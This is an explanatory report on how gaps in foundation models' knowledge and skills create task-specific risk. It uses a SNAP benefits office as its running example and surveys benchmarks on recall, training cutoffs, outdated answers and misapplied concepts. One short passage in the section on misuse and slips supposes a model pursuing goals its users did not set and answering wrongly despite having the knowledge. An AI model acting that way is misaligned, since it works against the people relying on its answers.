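# Gaps in what an AI model knows and can do: the risk to particular tasks, and how to test for it before relying on a model

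## When a gap in a model becomes a risk

A foundation model is an AI model that a company or laboratory trains on broad data and that other people reuse for many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known kind. Such a model can score well on average and still lack a fact or skill that a particular job needs. The organisation relying on it may find out only after wrong answers have gone out.

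An office that helps people in the United States claim food assistance might give its caseworkers a chatbot. A caseworker types in a client's question, the chatbot drafts an answer, and the caseworker corrects the draft or passes it on. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a real chatbot for this work, which the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. The federal government funds the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), but states run it, ten of them through counties or districts, so income thresholds, work requirements and renewal deadlines differ from place to place.

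The provider is the organisation that develops the underlying model and offers it to others. The deployer is the office, which uses the model for its own tasks. The caseworkers use a system, which includes the model, its settings, the office's instructions, any search tool or documents it can draw on, and the final human check. Clients receive the system's answers, which can be better or worse than those the model would give on its own.

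A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test questions or tasks for comparing models, and one exists for this job. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 SNAP questions from all fifty states and two territories, and the published scores are based on 230 of them. Each question comes with about seven criteria for a good answer, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. On October 12, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of them with web search and the chance to ask the client follow-up questions. An answer can miss a criterion without stating anything false, for example by leaving out a notice period, so the score is not the percentage of answers that are correct. A language model grades the answers, and in a trial it agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6% of the criteria.

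The experts who reviewed the results for Vals AI found that models did badly when the answer depended on what a particular office does, for instance when a client has missed an interview and needs a new one. Models also had trouble with some recent changes in the law, such as those on immigrants' eligibility. These are knowledge gaps, in which the model cannot supply facts the task needs, either because it never stored them (an encoding failure) or because an ordinary question does not bring them out (a recall failure). Accuracy also fell when a question required several rules at once, such as those on household composition, income deductions and a state threshold. A model that is given all the rules and still cannot combine them reliably has a skill gap.

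How complicated the rules look is a poor guide to where a model has gaps. Models scored almost as well in states where counties run the program (a median of 57.9%) as in other states (59.9%), even though county administration makes the rules look more complicated. Vals AI guesses that this is because the county-run states include very large ones, such as California and New York, whose rules appear more often in training data.

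### From a gap to an error that reaches someone

A gap does no harm merely by existing. A query has to touch it. The model then has to answer wrongly when it could have abstained, that is, declined to answer or said that it does not know. The wrong answer has to get past whoever checks it, and somebody has to lose something as a result. Task-specific risk is the product of these links:

expected loss = queries × exposure × wrong-answer rate × miss rate × cost per error

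The wrong-answer rate is a share of the queries that touch a gap, and the miss rate is a share of the wrong answers to those queries.

Suppose the office handles 10,000 queries a month and 5% of them, or 500, involve a gap in the model. The model answers 250 of those wrongly; for the rest it abstains, looks the answer up or guesses correctly. Reviewers miss 20% of the wrong answers, so 50 errors a month reach clients. If the average error costs $200 to put right, the loss is $10,000 a month. But the average can hide how serious some errors are. The 50 could include 48 clients who ring the wrong phone line and two families who never apply for help they were entitled to.

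| Link | In the example | How the office can measure it | How it can lower it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 5% of queries | Sort a sample of real queries by topic and see how many fall where the model fails tests | Send those topics straight to a specialist |
| Wrong-answer rate | 50% of queries that touch a gap | Ask the model questions with known answers; count errors and abstentions separately | Supply the local manual; instruct the model to abstain when the manual is silent |
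| Miss rate | 20% of wrong answers | Put known wrong drafts into a trial review queue | Have reviewers check the rule behind each draft |
| Cost per error | $200 on average | Follow up past errors | Catch errors while the client can still appeal or reapply |

Because the three rates are multiplied together, halving any one of them cuts the 50 errors to 25, so the office can start with whichever is easiest to change. Each change has a drawback. When the model abstains, for example, a person has to handle the query. The office also can't take its rates from published results. The closest published figure to a wrong-answer rate is the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions a model did not get right), which is measured on questions other than the office's own.

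The 20% miss rate in the example is probably too low. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's overall accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the unaided group got 38% right. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, so about four in five final answers were wrong. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, but on those, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would have got right alone.

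With a miss rate of 80%, the office's 250 wrong answers would produce 200 errors a month instead of the 50 in the example. A real office might do better, because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions and asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which a reviewer at work can do. Still, the experiment shows that having a trained person check the answers does not guarantee a low miss rate. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and the correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04. They reported following roughly 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality.

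Whether the office should use the model at all depends on how the 50 errors caused by gaps in the model compare with the number caseworkers would make without it. In the same experiment, unaided caseworkers averaged only 49% on the full test. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate (96% and above) averaged 76%.

The same gap can add almost nothing to the risk in one task and account for most of it in another. If the office uses the model only to put appointment letters into plain English, hardly any query touches a county's card-replacement rules, and exposure is close to zero. If it lets the public chat with the model directly, nobody reviews the answers, and all 250 wrong ones reach the public. The harm from an error varies just as widely. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski,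 Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that occasionally writes a false summary. This matters little to someone summarising a film review for themselves, but it could be serious when the document is a legal contract.

### Misuse, unwanted goals and slips

Misuse is a different risk because it comes from what the model can do. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing fake benefit notices depends on its skill, so a more capable model makes such fraud easier even though it has smaller gaps.

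A model that pursues goals its users did not set poses a different problem from a model with a gap. It may have the fact and the skill it needs and still give a wrong answer, so a test of its knowledge could find no problem. Remedies for a gap, such as supplying the missing document, would not address the cause.

One-off slips are harder to separate from gaps. Gosciak and colleagues mention the question of how to classify a cash gift from a relative. Chatbots built on GPT models generally answer correctly that it counts as income, even when the wording and settings vary a little, but they can still occasionally get it wrong. Such an occasional error is a slip, whereas a gap produces repeated errors on the same kind of case. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers will catch many slips but may miss a gap, since the model can give the same wrong answer both times. Slips also add to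 the chain's total. If the model errs on 1% of the 9,500 queries that touch no gap, reviewers will have another 95 wrong drafts a month to catch.

The difference between a slip and a skill gap is one of degree. A skill gap is an operation the model cannot carry out reliably, and how reliable it needs to be depends on the task. If a model calculates a self-employment deduction correctly seven times in ten, one could call the three errors slips, but when the deduction decides whether a family qualifies, they show a skill gap.

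### When the model looks the answer up

A model that lacks a fact but looks it up correctly still has a knowledge gap, because it cannot supply the fact itself. The system as a whole answers correctly, so the query counts towards exposure but not towards the wrong-answer rate, and it adds nothing to the expected loss. The gap becomes a risk again as soon as the search tool fails, the page goes out of date or someone switches search off to save money, which is a reason to keep recording it even while the answers are right.

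In a conversation that Vals AI published, a model filled part of a gap in its knowledge by search and abstained on the rest. A client, played by another model, asked how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri once eligibility ends. The model found the federal rule that states remove unused benefits after 274 days, with each state choosing whether to count from the last activity on the account or from the date it issued the benefits. It could not find which method Missouri uses, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It reported this instead of guessing, and advised the client to plan around the stricter method, counting from the date of issue. According to the notes that came with the question, Missouri uses that method, so a client who followed the advice would have lost nothing.

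In the study that Vals AI first published in June 2026, models limited to a single reply without web search met 28.2% of the criteria on average across the whole benchmark. Web search raised this only to 32.7%, while the chance to ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%, and the two together raised it to 58.4%. Much of the low starting score is therefore probably due to missing details about the user's situation rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. To answer whether a work bonus affects someone's benefits, for example, a model needs to know how large the bonus was, which it could not have learned in training. Search can find only published information, and many local procedures are not online.

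A model can find the right text and still misread it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tests AI tools for legal research on questions including whether states have authority to deduct SNAP debts from unemployment payments. The 20 reasoning errors it recorded followed regular patterns. In one, a tool had the relevant law available but, because of a gap in skill, mistook a statute allowing deductions for child support for authority to recover SNAP debts.

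### Two catalogues of AI risk

An organisation checking whether any of this applies to it might start with a catalogue of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which collects risks from existing lists and sorts them into 24 subdomains. It held over 1,700 risks by December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Gaps belong under subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers missing or poorly developed skills, conditions that training did not anticipate, disturbed or hostile inputs, and design mistakes. The catalogue puts misuse in a separate domain and AI systems that pursue their own goals in a separate subdomain.

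Subdomain 7.3 accounts for 9% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded and appears in 56% of their source documents. It is also the most frequent subdomain in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, with 253 of 988 classified incidents. Software classified these incidents. Their number can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well.

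*Poor model accuracy risk for AI* (2025), an entry in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, defines poor accuracy as performance "insufficient to the task it was designed for" and lists faulty engineering and changes in the inputs as possible causes. This definition suits older models built for one task better than it suits foundation models. A bank that built a model to approve loans could check whether it was good enough at that task, but nobody designed Claude or GPT for a specific task such as explaining Missouri's card rules.

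Both catalogues also split the chain across several entries. In MIT's scheme, a false statement to a client could go under "False or misleading information", and a caseworker's misplaced trust in it under "Overreliance and unsafe use". IBM lists hallucination separately from poor accuracy. This is reasonable for a catalogue meant to provide a shared vocabulary, but a deployer has to work out how the entries connect. Each entry is also the same for every model and date, although gaps close and new ones open. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports improvement on one question that models used to get wrong, whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can be eligible for SNAP.

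IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) aims, among other things, to determine which risks are relevant to particular use cases, and it describes software that uses a language model to identify them. There are many to choose from, as IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows 556 risks loaded in November 2025. Piorkowski and colleagues explain in more detail how to choose. They separate the use (the specific problem to solve) from its context (who works with the output, and where), from the model, and from the prompt (the inputs and instructions the model receives). Each can bring its own risks, but which ones matter depends on the use.

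Their trial design covers five risks from the atlas. A panel of five researchers listed fourteen conditions under which one of these risks might arise, and the team turned these into three questionnaires: one for whoever defines the use, one for the data scientist who selects the model, and one for when the use and the model are brought together. If the provider's documents don't show whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output as a potential risk. People then review the flagged risks and decide which are relevant.

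The five include hallucination but not poor accuracy. The general questions would still help the benefits office, because they cover who will use the output, whom it may affect, and what part the model plays in a larger process. The answers are relevant to the miss rate and to how serious an error would be. But the office can get figures for exposure and the wrong-answer rate only by testing the model on the questions its own clients ask.

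## Missing knowledge

The benefits office's model can fail to provide a fact for several unrelated reasons. Some facts never reached its training data, such as those in Missouri's password-protected policy memos or the office's own phone list. A rule that changed last week is too new to be in that data. A rural county's procedure for replacing a lost card may have been on the web for years, but only on one page, so the model is unlikely to have retained it. A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it in some contexts, such as when it gives the fact in English but not in Spanish.

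These gaps all look the same to the caseworker, who gets a wrong answer or none. In a test, rewording the question may bring out a fact the model has stored, but not one from a memo it was never given.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot reach

Earlier research mostly treated a wrong answer about an obscure subject as a sign that the model had never stored the fact. Studies from 2023 found that models did well on facts that many documents mention and badly on the rest, which looked like a storage problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to separate encoding failures, where the model never stored the fact (the empty shelves), from recall failures, where it stored the fact but fails to retrieve it (the lost keys).

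Their benchmark, WikiProfile, holds 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A language model picked out the facts and wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded a fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to any of its questions. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig, and comes with ten questions:

- Two test encoding. The model receives the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question at the end.
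- Four test knowledge, with no passage. Two follow the order of the source (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). Each pair has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one in more natural language.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times. The grade for a question q is

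g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

so abstentions and partly correct answers, which were rare, drop out. A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The researchers measured knowledge both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model can generate before it answers. They kept reasoning off when they measured encoding, since a model that reasons might work out an answer it had never stored.

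The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Models built for reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning probably works mainly by helping a model recall what it has stored, since the two rates should be much closer if lucky guesses explained the gains.

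Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall more of what they store. Google's Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what a model has learned. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became more common and peaked at 33% even with reasoning.

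Rare facts account for many of the recall failures. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most-viewed fifth (99.5%). But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap, adding 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

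Models also recall facts less reliably when a question reverses the order of the source text. Suppose a manual says that a certain form is for reporting a change of address. A client who needs to report one will ask which form to use, which reverses the manual's order. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the source's order and 74% when it reversed it. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had evidently stored the link and could recognise it. This contradicts a common explanation of the weakness, known as the "reversal curse", that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn that B is A. Changing only the wording of a question made no significant difference.

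The encoding figures come from favourable material. Providers very probably train on Wikipedia, and even its least-read pages cover subjects notable enough to have an article. A county's card-replacement procedure has no article, so the office can't assume that its model has encoded 95% of what caseworkers ask about. The researchers also left out facts that change over time.

However, the definitions make recall look worse than many users would find it. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets it right in one of two attempts with a helpful passage, but as known only if the model gets it right in all four attempts without one. Someone who asked GPT-5 only direct questions would fail to get about 17% of the facts it had encoded, rather than a quarter or more.

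### How rarity and model size combine

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested much more obscure material. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Energy, one of the broadest, has more than eight million works, while "school dropout prevention in rural areas" has 32. A checking service called SourceVerify looked up the 8,913 references that the models produced and compared their titles, authors, dates and other details with real records. The quality score, from 0 to 1, multiplies a reference's authenticity by its relevance to the topic. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed a curve:

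quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

- P is the number of parameters in the model, in billions.
- S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index. It stands in for the amount of training text about the topic, which providers don't reveal.
- α (1.48) and β (0.46) set how much a tenfold increase in P or S helps. The logarithms are to base 10.
- γ (−5.19) sets the starting level.
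- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

With these values, making a model ten times larger compensates for a literature about 1,600 times smaller.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A model stores far more facts than it has independent directions in its internal space, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one brings interference, or noise, from the others. Each appearance of a fact in the training data strengthens its signal, while more parameters give the model more directions, which reduces overlap and noise. The model recalls a fact when the ratio of signal to noise is high enough. Taking the logarithm of that ratio gives a sum like the one in the formula. The data fit this explanation, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

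A simpler approximation is a straight line, on which quality falls by about 0.08 for every tenfold drop in the size of a topic's literature. From a topic with a million works to one with a hundred is four such drops, so the line predicts a fall of 0.32. The formula gives something different:

| Model size | Quality at 1,000,000 works (formula) | Quality at 100 works (formula) | Quality at 100 works (straight line) |
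| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

The line fails for the small model because quality can't fall below zero. For the large model, it understates the drop because the curve is steepest in the middle. A tenfold change in the amount of literature changes quality by about 0.115 when quality is 0.5, but by only about 0.04 when it is 0.1 or 0.9.

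DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The straight line predicted 0.53 for rural school dropout. But this compares only two topics, with about ten references each. Across all 24 topics, this model's scores showed almost no correlation with the size of the literature, probably because most of the scores were close to the maximum. The correlation was positive in 37 of the 38 models, with a median of 0.55.

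The references that Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The larger model's knowledge extended further into less-cited work.

Size and topic together account for about 60% of the variation in scores, so models of the same size can still score very differently. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05. The office therefore couldn't use the formula to predict how its own model will do, and it usually won't know P. It could still use the idea behind S by ranking its topics by how much public text exists about each and testing those with the least text first.

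Smith and colleagues studied only scholarly references in English, using one prompt. They could not vary the training data to test whether frequency causes recall. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, and the other authors checked its accuracy by comparing its results with 301 human ratings. In that check, SourceVerify classified no fabricated references as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones.

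### Absent or out of reach?

According to Calderon and colleagues, a rare fact is usually in the model but hard to reach. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether a rare fact is missing or just hard to reach, because they never gave a model the first half of a citation to see whether it could finish it. Their signal-and-noise account blurs the distinction, since a faint trace that is lost in noise with one prompt might surface with another that gives more context. "Rare" also means different things in the two papers. A fact from a little-read Wikipedia article appears in that article and probably in some copies elsewhere, while a paper on rural school dropout may have left almost no trace in the training data.

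*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from common to very obscure facts. In the hardest tier, a model may have to name the field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and give a paper, colleague or institution as proof. Reasoning helped most in the third and fourth tiers and not at all in the seventh. Reasoning recovers stored facts far more often than missing ones, so this pattern suggests that many moderately rare facts are stored but hard to retrieve, and that the rarest are mostly absent.

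A tester can apply the same logic to the office's own questions. Suppose the model fails 100 of them with reasoning off, but gets 45 of those right in most of several runs with reasoning on. Those 45 were probably recall failures. The office should keep reasoning on and add more questions of the kinds that cause such failures, especially reversed ones.

The tester then turns the other 55 into multiple-choice questions with four equally plausible options. Guessing would get about 14 right. If the model gets 16, it probably lacks the facts, and if it gets 40, it has stored many of them. More prompting won't recover a fact the model lacks and may produce a guess. The tester should record that the topic needs a document or a person, and later test the whole system with the document in place.

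A newer model of the same size is unlikely to fill gaps in an older one's knowledge. Across 93 open models, Li found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At a given size, it rose by 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small recent models can match much larger old ones on reasoning tests, so an office that switched to a smaller model because of those scores could lose facts it had relied on the old model for.

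Li's choice of questions somewhat favours the link with size. Li used six increasingly capable models to sort the questions into tiers, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a weaker model had succeeded where a stronger one failed. Li also scores an abstention no higher than an error. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 while it refused much more often, so it may have become more cautious without losing the knowledge.

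### Training cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date its provider gives for the end of its knowledge. Its effective cutoff is the point at which tests show that knowledge running out, which can vary by subject.

For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that first became public around that month. They fitted a curve made up of a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to each model's monthly accuracy. The measured boundary in the table below is the first month on the low plateau. The last column gives the range in which 90% of the boundaries fell when the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample of questions.

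| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

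The Claude and Gemini dates are less exact than they look, because the measured boundary is where the decline in knowledge ends. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline begins in October 2025, eight months before the stated cutoff, so the model already knows less about January 2026 than about earlier periods, even though that month falls before the cutoff. Its boundary also varies by subject, from March 2026 for the movements of whole markets to August 2026, the latest month the method could detect, for economic policy and public affairs.

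A model has less knowledge of the months just before its training data end because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards. The first news reports of a new benefits rule come out within days, but guides, court decisions and forum answers follow much later. Training data that end in June 2026 contain years of writing about 2023 but only a few weeks' worth about May 2026. In Smith and colleagues' terms, a recent fact has a weak signal because it is still rare.

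*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a language model for classical Chinese with a deliberate cutoff of 1840. In tests on histories written later, the model's knowledge of events declined gradually, starting before 1840. Most of its material on the period came from court chronicles that stop in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856.

Modern models show the same pattern with words and software. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) asked models to define new Korean words, and five models that it followed over time could define only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When functions had changed between versions, models were less accurate on more recent versions. Closeness to the cutoff did not explain this. Programmers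 had probably had less time to publish code that used those versions.

Recent web crawls still contain a lot of outdated material, which also makes a model's effective cutoff earlier, according to Cheng and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025). *LLMLagBench* tested a range of models on 1,713 news questions and found that Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, scored lower on events after February 2023. Its average score dropped from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93, and then to 0.05 for events from December 2024 onwards. Some of the first drop may be due to caution, because refusals rose from 29% to 47% at the same point.

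Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok 4 gave November 2023, about a year before its knowledge ran out in the tests. Knowledge can also continue for a few months past a stated cutoff, as it does for the GPT models in the table. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the upper limit of a model's knowledge, except where a provider later adds facts to the model's standing instructions. It would be sensible for the office to test facts from the year before the stated cutoff as if they were rare, and to assume that the model lacks anything newer than its release.

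### Old answers that displace new ones

A model can also have stored a recent change and still give the old answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models in Vietnamese which province old addresses belong to. They counted a model as having stored the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models met this threshold.

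When the question did not mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Most of the time they named the old one, often with no sign that anything had changed. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month brought back the correct answers in up to 100% of cases for the best models. Putting today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, was much less effective. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers.

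Such gaps are therefore easy to misjudge. A tester who asked only plain questions would conclude that most of the 20 models had never learned of the reform, while one who mentioned the reform in every question would overestimate how well the models answer a person who types in an old address. The office could have the same problem with recent changes to immigrants' eligibility for SNAP, where Vals AI's reviewers noticed errors. It would need to ask each question first as a client would and then again with a date, to see whether the model lacks the new rule or knows it but defaults to the old one.

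The test should also include rules that have not changed. When the question included a date, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign addresses in unaffected provinces to neighbouring ones.

Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because an address that names an abolished district could suggest that the user wants the old map. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in most cases, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave only the old one for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

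Claude Haiku 5.5 and three other models knew more about the merger of the provinces than about the changes to individual wards. They could give the new province for 68–84% of the old wards, but the name of the new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed. Newspapers everywhere reported the merger of the provinces, while many of the new wards have no Wikipedia article.

### Languages and regions

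The Vietnamese reform also shows that a fact can be rare in training data and still come up every day. It changed every postal address in the country, yet only one of the 26 open models that Phan and Nguyen ran themselves showed knowledge of it.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 commercial models on new Korean words that had appeared before the models' cutoffs. On average, the models could define 34.7% of the words, and 51.7% when given a single example sentence. A model from a local developer won't necessarily do better. HyperCLOVA X 007, from the Korean company Naver, defined 33.8%, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash defined 64.9%. These two models have different cutoffs, so they were not tested on exactly the same words.

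FinCutBench allows a more direct comparison, because half of its questions are in English about the US market and half are in Chinese about the Chinese market. GPT-6 Astra got 67.1% of the English questions right and 57.4% of the Chinese ones. The gap was 10 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. The other six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8, showed no significant difference. These gaps could come from the language or the market, because Li and colleagues did not ask about the US market in Chinese or the Chinese market in English.

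The Korean and Vietnamese benchmarks have the same limitation, because neither asks its questions in a second language. An office with many Spanish-speaking clients could run its own test by asking a few dozen questions about its county in both English and Spanish. If the model answers a question correctly in English but not in Spanish, it has stored the fact but doesn't retrieve it when asked in Spanish. If it fails in both languages, translating the client's question into English won't help.

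## Missing skills

When a model lacks a fact, the office can supply a document that contains it, but the model still has to apply it correctly. Under the federal SNAP rules, for example, a household that includes someone aged 60 or over has to meet the net income limit but not the limit on gross income (income before deductions). A model might explain this rule correctly and then draft a refusal for a family that includes a 67-year-old grandmother because the family's gross income is too high.

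A skill is an operation a model performs reliably across the range of cases in a task. A single answer, right or wrong, doesn't show whether the model has the skill. To find out whether a model can apply the income limits often enough for the work, the office would have to test it on large and small households, with and without older members, living on wages, pensions or self-employment.

The wrong refusal could still come from a gap in knowledge, if the model failed to recall the rule while working on the case. A tester can check by putting the rule into the prompt beside the family's details. If the model now gets the case right, recall was probably the problem. If it still gets the case wrong, it can't apply the rule. But quoting one rule also shows the model which rule matters, and finding that rule in a long manual is a skill too, so the tester should run the case again with the whole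 manual in the prompt.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that can define a concept fail to use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

An exam covers only a tiny share of the questions one could ask about a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The paper expresses this formally:

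- An interpretation f labels every statement or example relevant to a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*.
- A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if they hold f*. None of the misunderstandings that people actually have would get them through it.
- A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on every question in the keystone but differs from f* somewhere else.

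An exam built from keystones is therefore a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

The researchers took a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

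| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1) |

The paper doubles the share of wrong answers on the yes-or-no task so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing, which gives the reported rate of 0.55.

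Some models also contradicted themselves. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fit it, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme. To measure how common this was, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query which were which. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%.

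The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues point to errors they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the same tasks. Students sometimes recite definitions they can't use, and the researchers concede that one might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before judging that the student understands it. When they required some correct applications as well as a correct definition, the models did only modestly better on further applications.

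In an automated version of the test, each model wrote questions, answered them and graded its own answers, and the grades were unexpected about 31% of the time. The paper treats this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also wrongly approve a bad answer. But a one-off mistake in answering or grading counts as misunderstanding too, so the figure could be too high.

These models are old, so current ones may fail at different rates. The experiment still shows that quizzing a model on what the rules say is a poor test of whether it can apply them.

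Reasoning doesn't always help with this kind of problem. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tests whether models notice falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition, of a standby component that takes over after a failure, left out the condition that the failure be in the primary component. The model supplied the missing condition from its own knowledge and accepted the text as correct. In other cases, a model noticed the problem in its reasoning and then dismissed it. The researchers chose these cases because reasoning models had failed on them, so they don't show how often reasoning hurts. But a model might make the same mistake if the office asked it to check whether a letter to clients leaves out a condition.

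### From single steps to whole tasks

Much of the evidence on longer tasks concerns agents, systems in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a case database. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) brought together 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorted more than sixty named kinds of error into six groups: wrong tool calls, poor planning, decline over long tasks, bad coordination between agents, safety failures, and faults in the benchmarks themselves. Many of the figures come from models that are now old, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

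Sometimes an agent fails because it can't do one step. It may call a tool that doesn't exist, or give the right tool the wrong values. When a request leaves out something the tool needs, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. For example, an agent calculating a benefit will get the amount wrong if it makes up the household size, even if all its later calculations are correct.

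In other cases a model can do each step of a task but not all of them together. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and about 65% with software that formally checks plans. Albayaydh and colleagues report that as the number of constraints grew, agents lost track of them.

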